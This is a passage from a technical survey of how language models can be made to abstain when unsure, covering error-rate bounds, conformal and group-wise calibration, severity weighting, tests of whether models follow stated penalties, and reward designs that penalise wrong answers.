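2. For each candidate threshold, calculate the error rate among the accepted answers and an upper bound on the true rate.
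3. Choose the most permissive threshold whose upper bound is within the target.

The simplest bound, named after Hoeffding, is

upper bound = errors / n + √( ln(1/γ) / 2n )

where n is the number of accepted answers and γ is the chance of the bound being too low. The more thresholds a researcher tries, the more likely one of them is to pass by luck. To allow for this, the theorem divides the total permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the K candidates, so that γ = δ/K. The Clopper–Pearson bound does the same job with the exact binomial distribution and usually leaves a narrower margin.

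Suppose there are 2,000 labelled questions, a target of 10%, δ = 5% and three candidate thresholds.

| Accepted | Errors | Error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 1,600 | 128 | 8.0% | 11.6% | 9.6% |

The Hoeffding bound permits 1,200 answers, or 60% coverage. The exact bound permits 1,600, or 80%, from the same data.

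The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the method uses it only to rank answers. A threshold in bits of semantic entropy works as well as one in probabilities. If a score ranks answers badly, the method accepts fewer of them, or reports that no threshold meets the target.

The guarantee requires that future questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, that the model and its settings stay the same, and that the candidate thresholds be fixed before anyone sees the labels. It covers only what the labels count as an error. For open-ended questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.6 on a measure of sentence similarity. This test is risky because, as Hoche and colleagues found, such measures can rate contradictory answers as very similar.

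Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used semantic entropy from ten samples as the score and repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the questions, half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows results for three of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Errors at a 10% target | Coverage | Errors at a 5% target | Coverage |
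|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 4.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Average error rates stayed within the target in almost every case, though the weaker models had to answer fewer questions to achieve this. The exception in the table is Vicuna-13B at the 5% target. The method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those was above the target. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, which counts a run that finds no threshold as a success, but it means a threshold deserves less trust if the method only occasionally finds one.

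The experiments also depart from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration data as a threshold and used δ instead of δ/K. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. The results are therefore evidence that the procedure works on these questions, rather than a test of the theorem.

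All seven models are old and small. Newer models make fewer errors and should reach higher coverage, but the guarantee would be no stronger because it depends on the labelled data, not the model.

### How conformal methods differ

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, rather than one answer or none. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. The first step is to score how poorly the correct answer to each labelled question fits the model's predictions, then sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled questions, the cut-off is the 90th score. The set for a new question contains every candidate that scores no higher than the cut-off.

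If the set for a child's dose is "7.5 ml" and "3.6 ml", the guarantee may hold, but the parent still doesn't know which dose to give. Wang and colleagues think the wrong candidates in such sets severely limit their practical use. A set can still help a pharmacist, who can tell which candidate is right, or serve as a prompt to ask which syrup the parent has.

"Coverage" also has a different meaning in conformal prediction, where it is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, not the share of questions the system answers. "90% coverage" can therefore describe a system that never abstains or one that abstains on a tenth of questions.

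Some methods adapt conformal ideas to single answers, but they control different quantities. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes three such methods. Conformal risk control limits the expected value of a loss. COIN limits the error rate among accepted answers with high probability. LEC, a more recent method, requires the expected number of accepted errors to be at most the target rate times the expected number of accepted answers, which lets it choose less conservative thresholds. The difference matters to anyone who will calibrate a system only once, because an average error rate of 5% could mean that half of all calibrations give 2% and the other half 8%.

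Xu and colleagues instead let the user choose what share of questions the model should answer, then calculate a lower bound on how often those answers are correct. Suppose a model gets 60% of 999 labelled questions right, and a threshold that lets it answer half of all questions keeps at least 75% of its correct answers. The bound is then about 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 90%. Across six datasets, their best method's answers were correct 75.0% of the time on average. At L = 3, a system with that accuracy would score the same as one that never answered.

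### Why one limit for all questions can miss the costly ones

Suppose a system answers 900 trivia questions with 27 errors and 100 questions about doses with 20 errors. Its overall error rate is 4.7%, which meets a 5% limit, but it gets one in five dose questions wrong. The guarantee on the overall error rate holds, but it doesn't protect the people who asked about doses.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using groups based on subject and difficulty. They calibrated a single threshold to limit the error rate to 10%, then moderately changed the mix of groups in the test questions. The error rate within a group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

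The proposed remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group and divide the permitted chance of failure among the groups. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of three small models then exceeded the limit in none of 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the same models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the limit slightly in one group.

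Separate thresholds need enough labelled examples in every group. For an overall chance of failure of 5%, the exact bound requires at least the following numbers of accepted answers in a group, even if none of them are wrong.

| Error limit | One group | Each of ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

A single error raises these numbers considerably. The highest-stakes questions need the strictest limits and so the most labelled examples, but these questions may be rare and may need an expert to label them.

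Salem and colleagues designed their method to treat groups equally, so it would need two changes to protect questions where an error could do serious harm. It applies the same 10% limit to every group, but doses might need a 1% limit, while 20% might be enough for trivia. It also retests a question that fails its own group's threshold against the threshold of a broader group, so a doubtful answer about a dose could fail the strict test for doses and still reach the parent under the general one.

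The groups also have to reflect how much harm an error would do. Salem and colleagues' grouping would put the nurse and the student together, because both ask the same question. In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) go further, training a system to choose a risk level for each question and then give one answer, a set of answers or none. But they still guarantee only the system's average performance, not its performance on any one question.

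Mohandas offers a guarantee on the error rate for each question, with a limit that can be stricter where errors would do more harm. His method samples many answers to the same question and counts how many are invalid. By his formula, certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 samples, even if every one is valid. The method also needs a way to tell valid answers from invalid ones, and a system that could do this reliably could simply check the one answer it meant to give.

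### Limits weighted by severity

Another approach keeps one limit but counts costly questions more heavily. If each question has a weight w, the weighted error rate is

Σ w (over the wrong answers given) / Σ w (over all the answers given)

With a weight of 1 for trivia and 9 for doses, the system with 27 trivia errors and 20 dose errors has a weighted error rate of (27 + 180) / (900 + 900), or 11.5%, so it now exceeds the 5% limit.

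Weighting still lets a system offset harmful errors by answering low-stakes questions correctly, and only a separate limit on the error rate for doses prevents this. If the system answered 9,000 trivia questions instead of 900, with the same 3% error rate, the weighted rate would drop to 4.5% and the system would pass, although one dose in five would still be wrong.

A weighted limit is also harder to guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to counts of right and wrong answers, so it can't account for errors of different sizes. Hoeffding's bound can be adapted to the average harm per answer, but if harm runs from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 1, the margin becomes nine times as wide. Keeping it as narrow as before takes 81 times as many labelled answers.

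Khanmohammadi and colleagues estimated how much a weighted limit would reduce coverage. Their study covers five open-weight models, with roughly 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters, and three datasets: SLAKE (radiology and anatomy), GMAI-MMBench (many clinical fields) and PATH-VQA (pathology). They sorted 41 question types into tiers of low, moderate and high harm, weighted 1, 3 and 9. A language model drafted the tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician did.

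They then looked for the largest share of the weighted workload that a system could accept while keeping the weighted error rate at or below 20%. The table shows results for BICR, a probe trained to lower its confidence when an answer doesn't depend on the image.

| Dataset | Accuracy: low harm | Moderate harm | High harm | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, weights 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
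| SLAKE | 79.3% | 59.4% | 43.3% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 38.1% | 44.6% | 50.4% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| PATH-VQA | none in this tier | 48.5% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The weights roughly halved coverage on SLAKE for every confidence score tested, but slightly raised it on GMAI-MMBench for the scores that accepted any answers. Coverage fell on SLAKE because the models were least accurate on the questions where errors would do the most harm. On GMAI-MMBench, they were better at diagnosing diseases and grading their severity than at judging image quality, so the larger weights fell on the tasks they did best. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is least reliable where its errors would do the most harm.

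About half of the fall on SLAKE comes from the way the study counts coverage. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the dataset but only 5.3% of the answers that BICR accepted under equal weights. If a system kept accepting the same answers, its coverage would drop from 34.6% to about 27.6% just because the rejected questions now weigh more. The rest of the fall comes from rejecting more answers to meet the weighted limit.

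The study applies a single confidence threshold to all three tiers, so it doesn't test the higher threshold that Chow's rule sets for more harmful questions. Its unweighted results suggest that separate thresholds can also raise coverage. Neurosurgery was the department where the models were most accurate, and a separate threshold for it could have accepted 95% of its questions at a 20% limit, compared with 4.5% for GMAI-MMBench as a whole.

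All these coverage figures assume the best possible threshold, because the researchers chose each one on the same answers they used to measure coverage. They are the highest coverage each confidence score could achieve on those answers, and they are not guaranteed to hold for new ones. A hospital would have to calibrate the threshold on its own labelled cases, add a safety margin and accept lower coverage. It would also have to decide whether a 20% error rate is tolerable, because if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, answering at that rate only breaks even.

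## Whether models act on a stated penalty

Chow's rule gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, but a language model may not follow it. Researchers test this by putting the scoring rule in the prompt and asking the same questions several times, changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. They check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises and whether it abstains on the right questions.

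### What following the rule requires

Suppose a model's confidence in its answers to three questions is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. If it followed the rule, it would decide as follows.

| Question | Confidence | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| B | 0.80 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| C | 0.60 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |

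Raising the threshold should only turn answers into abstentions. If a model declined question B at 0.75 but answered it at 0.9, either it wasn't following the rule or its confidence had changed. The abstention rate doesn't show which questions a model declines. At 0.75 the model should abstain on one question in three, but it could reach that rate by declining A instead of C.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for following a stated threshold.

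1. Abstaining has to be an available reply.
2. The model has to compare the threshold with the probability that its answer is correct.
3. The model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it.

A sentence such as "you may reply 'I don't know'" helps only with the first requirement, but it can make a model abstain more often by itself. If a researcher adds that sentence and a penalty at the same time, extra abstentions don't show that the penalty had any effect.

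### The case for stating the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stated scoring rules, which they call open rubrics, because most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model could score higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". The tenth gave minimal credit.

Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the problem. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini declined 2.6% and got 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank o4-mini first, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, which suggests that much of its apparent deficit had come from abstaining.

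The same problem can discourage developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no rule stated, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, in one case from 71% to 61%. With a stated rule, it raised the score of every model at every penalty. At zero penalty, though, the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.

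### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to the four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At 0.75, for example, they told the model to abstain if its answer was less than 75% likely to be correct, and added that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

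All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives their average points per question on the penalty scale, where always abstaining earns 0. Moon quotes the figures in the last two columns from the study's supplementary tables.

| Model | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
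| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating a penalty of 1 helped every model. But at penalties of 3 and 9, a program that replied "I abstain" to everything would have outscored all four. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means it got at least one question in six wrong, since each error lost 9 points and correct answers could only raise the total.

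Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, which does lose points even when a model follows the rule exactly. But a model with accurate confidence would also lose points if it only partly responded to the threshold, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

This is the most direct evidence on frontier models, though newer versions have come out since the queries were run in February 2026. It covers one kind of question and essentially one wording of the rule, and the researchers used each company's default settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models.

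### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

A second experiment found almost no response to the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with a procedure called RiskEval. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "ABSTAIN", stated a penalty for a wrong answer, and asked for a confidence figure. Across penalties from 0.1 to 100, the abstention rate and the stated confidence barely changed.

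Ideally, a model's confidence in its answers stays the same when the penalty for a wrong answer changes. But if the model also abstains at the same rate, it is failing to act on the penalty, because at a penalty of 100 it should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if a program had made the decision by comparing the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 plus the penalty, so at high penalties the result is close to the negative of the share of questions answered wrongly.

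| Model | Model decides | Program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The program helped all ten models a great deal, but none scored above zero, so always abstaining would still have been better. GPT-5-nano's score of almost exactly zero means the program withheld nearly all its answers. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, four of the ten models scored zero or slightly above. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the models were usually right, and the program made little difference.

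Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. That fits GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini's calibration error was about 0.09. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because its average confidence there was 0.67 and its calibration error 0.58. A model with such inflated confidence would answer far too many questions even if it followed the rule. But inflated confidence can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's behavior, since at high penalties its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

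The prompt may have contributed to the low abstention, because it asked the model for its "best answer". In a second version, the researchers added an instruction to abstain if the confidence figure was too low, but this changed almost nothing. The closed models in the study were mostly small or fast versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, so the results may not apply to the same companies' flagship models. The results for Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K rest on only 128 questions each.

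### The effect of naming abstention

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of offering abstention. He tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering four families at three stages of training each. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame. The prompt stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half the conditions it also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

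The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. The last three rows show larger models that Moon tested less extensively.

| Model | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With line: no rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Mean of the twelve | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
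| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

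Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and two other models had plenty of room, and their abstention still rose by at most 3.4 points with the line. A model could also follow the rule and abstain at a constant rate if it thought nearly every answer was less than 50% likely to be correct. Moon can't exclude this, but such beliefs would be too pessimistic. With recalibrated P(True) scores and a threshold of 0.5, a program could answer 46% of the questions on average and get 71% of those right.

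The decisions made without the line are harder to reconcile with the rule. Moon looked for questions on which a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions across thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, and on 40% for OLMo 3 7B.

Other wording changes also mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention was 24% when Moon stated the rule as points lost for errors, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered it to 9%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, raised it to 55%. The line with the large effect both names abstention and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon didn't test these separately. Naming abstention probably matters more, since asking for brevity lowered abstention and the "I don't know" instruction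 raised it.

More capable models are also sensitive to whether the prompt mentions abstention. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models PopQA questions, first without mentioning abstention and then with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini's abstention rate rose from 3% to 71%, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's from 0.1% to 30%, and Llama-3-8B's from 4% to 99.8%. The Llama model gave almost no answers, though it could answer about a third of the questions correctly.

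A good score doesn't prove compliance either. Without the extra line, all twelve versions in the main study scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining. OLMo 2 32B scored well above that baseline, at 0.33 points per question. It chose fairly good questions to answer, but its abstention rate hardly changed across the three thresholds, at 40%, 36% and 37%.

### When the probability is supplied

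A model might fail because it can't estimate its chance of being right, so Moon supplied the probability. The prompt included a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated chance that this answer was correct (say, 80%), and the scoring rule. It then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that follows the rule should give an answer with an 80% chance of being correct when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9.

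Moon measured the response on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires. The twelve versions averaged 0.037. With stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B was equally likely to give or withhold an answer at probabilities of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68, which rose with the threshold but not by enough. For Tulu 3 8B, the corresponding probabilities were 0.11, 0.07 and 0.05, so they fell when they should have risen.

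The models did better on an abstract version that gave the numbers without a question or answer. The average rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3 8B reached 0.48. Some models therefore have some ability to compare two numbers but use it less when their own answer is present. One reason may be that Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded fairly well even with a question present, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these models were asked questions with no probability supplied, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points. A model may therefore apply a threshold to a number in the prompt but not to its own uncertainty.

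Whether the models decline the right questions is less clear. Moon compared each model's abstentions with those of a program that declined the same number of questions, those with the lowest P(True). Without the extra line, the models gave up about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the program. But this figure ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the twelve versions and changed considerably with the grading method. Many replies avoided the question without openly declining, so a grader that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" misses them. With the line, the 7 to 9% of questions that the models answered were about as well chosen as the program's.

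### Changing the reward for abstaining

Most of these experiments give abstention a fixed value of 0 or vary it together with the threshold. Zong and colleagues changed the three payoffs one at a time. In their full prompt, I-CALM, they ask the model for a confidence figure, state the payoffs and add five principles, including telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. If the model abstains, they then ask for its best guess, which shows whether abstaining avoided an error or gave up a correct answer.

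If a correct answer earns a, an error loses b and abstaining earns g, answering pays when

p > (g + b) / (a + b)

The table applies this formula to four sets of payoffs that Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last two columns show what the model did.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
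| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, which agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, and Zong and colleagues conclude that it is the most effective payoff. But GPT-5 mini was still far from maximising its points. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, it should have abstained every time, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could answer correctly.

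The full I-CALM prompt helped GPT-5 mini choose which questions to answer. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. With them, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The request for a confidence figure had an even larger effect, since without it the model answered only 25%. However, the announced payoffs were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, so answers that are right 64.5% of the time earn an average of 0.29 points, less than the 0.40 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini would again have scored more by never answering, and the same is true of the Gemini and Llama models.

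I-CALM's main comparison covers small versions of commercial models and one 8-billion-parameter open model, so its results, like RiskEval's, may not apply to flagship models. It does show that insensitivity to penalties isn't confined to small open models.

### Why the results differ

Two other studies, both described by Moon, support the finding of Kalai and colleagues that some large models respond to the stakes, but inaccurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should decline only its least likely guesses. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would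 have earned the most points.

Differences between the models probably explain much of the contrast between that finding and Moon's. Moon also gave his four released models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, with the same wording of the rule, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The questions and wording were close to those in the frontier experiment, so the models are the most obvious remaining difference. The comparison isn't exact, because Moon limited replies to 256 tokens and used a different grader.

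Size alone can't explain whether a model acts on a stated penalty. In three families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more when he supplied the probability, but the 32-billion-parameter models still abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold. RiskEval tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are many times larger, and found them unresponsive too.

The type of question has a large effect on how often a model abstains. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions on SimpleQA and 3% on PopQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, it declined at most 46%, even at penalties of 10 or more, because it answered at least 54% of the questions incorrectly. A model may be more willing to admit that it doesn't know an obscure date than to give up on a problem it has worked on for a long time. None of the studies tests that explanation directly.

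The choice between reward and penalty wording seems less important. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check with penalties, and in Moon's tests the two wordings gave abstention rates of 24% and 20%. It may matter more that Kalai and colleagues' prompt stated the threshold, while RiskEval's stated only the points, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 9 means a threshold of 0.9. Wu and colleagues' study supports this explanation, because models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. But stating the threshold did not help Moon's small models.

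Naming abstention as an option strongly affects how often models abstain, but it can't explain RiskEval's flat results, since every prompt there named "ABSTAIN" as a reply. A direct comparison, which no study described here has made, would give one flagship model the same questions with both wordings, with and without a line offering abstention, at several thresholds.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

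If a model doesn't apply the threshold, a program can apply it instead. Moon had each model answer every question, recalibrated its P(True) scores with labelled questions, and released only the answers whose recalibrated score exceeded the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can't increase the share of questions answered, though it can when the models decide for themselves whether to answer.

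The table compares this with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the line that mentions abstaining. The last two columns give the gain over always abstaining, on the scale that rewards abstaining instead of penalising errors.

| Threshold | Coverage, model | Coverage, program | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, program | Gain, model | Gain, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
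| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The program had a clear advantage at 0.5. The models' few answers there were more accurate, but the models declined many other questions that were worth answering. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 both approaches scored within 0.01 of always abstaining.

These results depend on labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions. When Moon recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored 0.066 lower than it would have by always abstaining. That implies that about 52% of its answers were right, when each should have had at least a 75% chance of being right.

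Answers with the same score may be right more often on one set of questions than on another. Suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.95 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA but only 50% on PopQA. A program calibrated on TriviaQA would treat answers with that score as 80% likely to be right and release them at a threshold of 0.75. The scores still rank the PopQA answers in the same order, but the cut-off is in the wrong place.

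The error was harmless in the other direction. When the program was recalibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it seemed too cautious at first but still beat the models' own decisions by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5. A clinic can't rely on such luck, so if it calibrated a threshold on trivia, or even on adult doses, it would have to check that threshold again on children's doses.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

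Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to apply the threshold itself. He trained small add-on sets of weights on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training example for each question gave an answer if the recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon trained the model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it on other thresholds. He trained a later version with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test questions answered, with the external program for comparison.

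| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17 | 31 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64 | 27 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| External program | 68 | 36 | 27 | 10 | 1 |

With two training thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a higher threshold should make it answer fewer. It may have had too little to learn from, since only 3.3% of the examples at 0.9 called for an answer. With four training thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose and reversed its decisions on only 0.1% of them. It also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training, but not at 0.75.

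The second version still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. At thresholds not used in training, the model's decisions should have matched the program's decisions at the same threshold better than the program's decisions at neighbouring thresholds, but they never did. The test checked whether the model had learned the training rule exactly, so failing it doesn't mean that the threshold had no effect on the model's decisions. The improvement was also seen in only one training run, which used 50% more examples, and the extra examples may account for part of it.

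Changing the prompt weakened the learned caution in both versions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions answered at the 0.75 threshold rose from 1% to about 93% for the version trained on two thresholds, and from about 6% to 93% for the version trained on four. When he stated the rule as penalties, the first version answered 32 to 42% of questions and did not become more cautious as the penalty grew. A company that tested only the training wording could release a model whose caution disappears when a user asks for a short answer.

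Moon also checked whether the model had learned something about its own knowledge. He trained a copy on labels from a different model, and this copy chose questions roughly as well. So OLMo 3 had probably learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones it would get wrong.

In a separate trial, he trained OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated confidence, so that a program could compare that figure with the threshold. In two of the three runs, the model ended up stating 29% for about 99% of its answers, so the figure was useless for choosing between them. The external program, using P(True) from the original model, gained 0.036 points per question at a threshold of 0.75. It lost points with 100 labelled questions but gained points with 200.

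Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, its score at 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088. Its own labels helped it choose questions better than another model's labels did, and its stated confidence became varied enough for a program to use. These results come from one training run and 500 questions, but they suggest that the failures on OLMo 3 don't apply to every model.

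## Training models to know when to abstain

Moon trained his models on examples of when to answer and when to decline. The other common approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, largely determines what the model learns about abstaining.

### How the usual reward teaches guessing

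The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, as in an exam with no penalty for errors. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct therefore has an expected reward 0.05 higher than "I don't know". Over thousands of updates, training reinforces lucky guesses but never "I don't know".

This reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model's average stated confidence was 1.00 on a set of correct answers and 0.98 on a set of incorrect ones.

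In an early experiment reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with the usual reward and with one that penalised errors, then scored both versions at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. At a threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, an error lost t and abstaining earned 0. The usual reward led to lower scores on both datasets. On TriviaQA, the average score per question was −0.13 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the penalty. On NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine, the averages were −0.35 and −0.04.

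### Penalties for wrong answers

The simplest fix is to use the scoring rule from the exam as the reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error. Mohamadi, Wang and Li call this reinforced hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained with no penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The one trained with a penalty of 1 got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

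They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the results for three of the five penalties. Its last three columns show how many points per 100 problems these results would earn under each scoring rule.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
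| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each of these models scores best under the penalty it was trained with. The model trained at L = 10 gave up about three correct answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not for homework. When all five penalties are included, the model trained with the penalty being tested scored best in only three of the five cases, though the models trained with neighbouring penalties were close behind.

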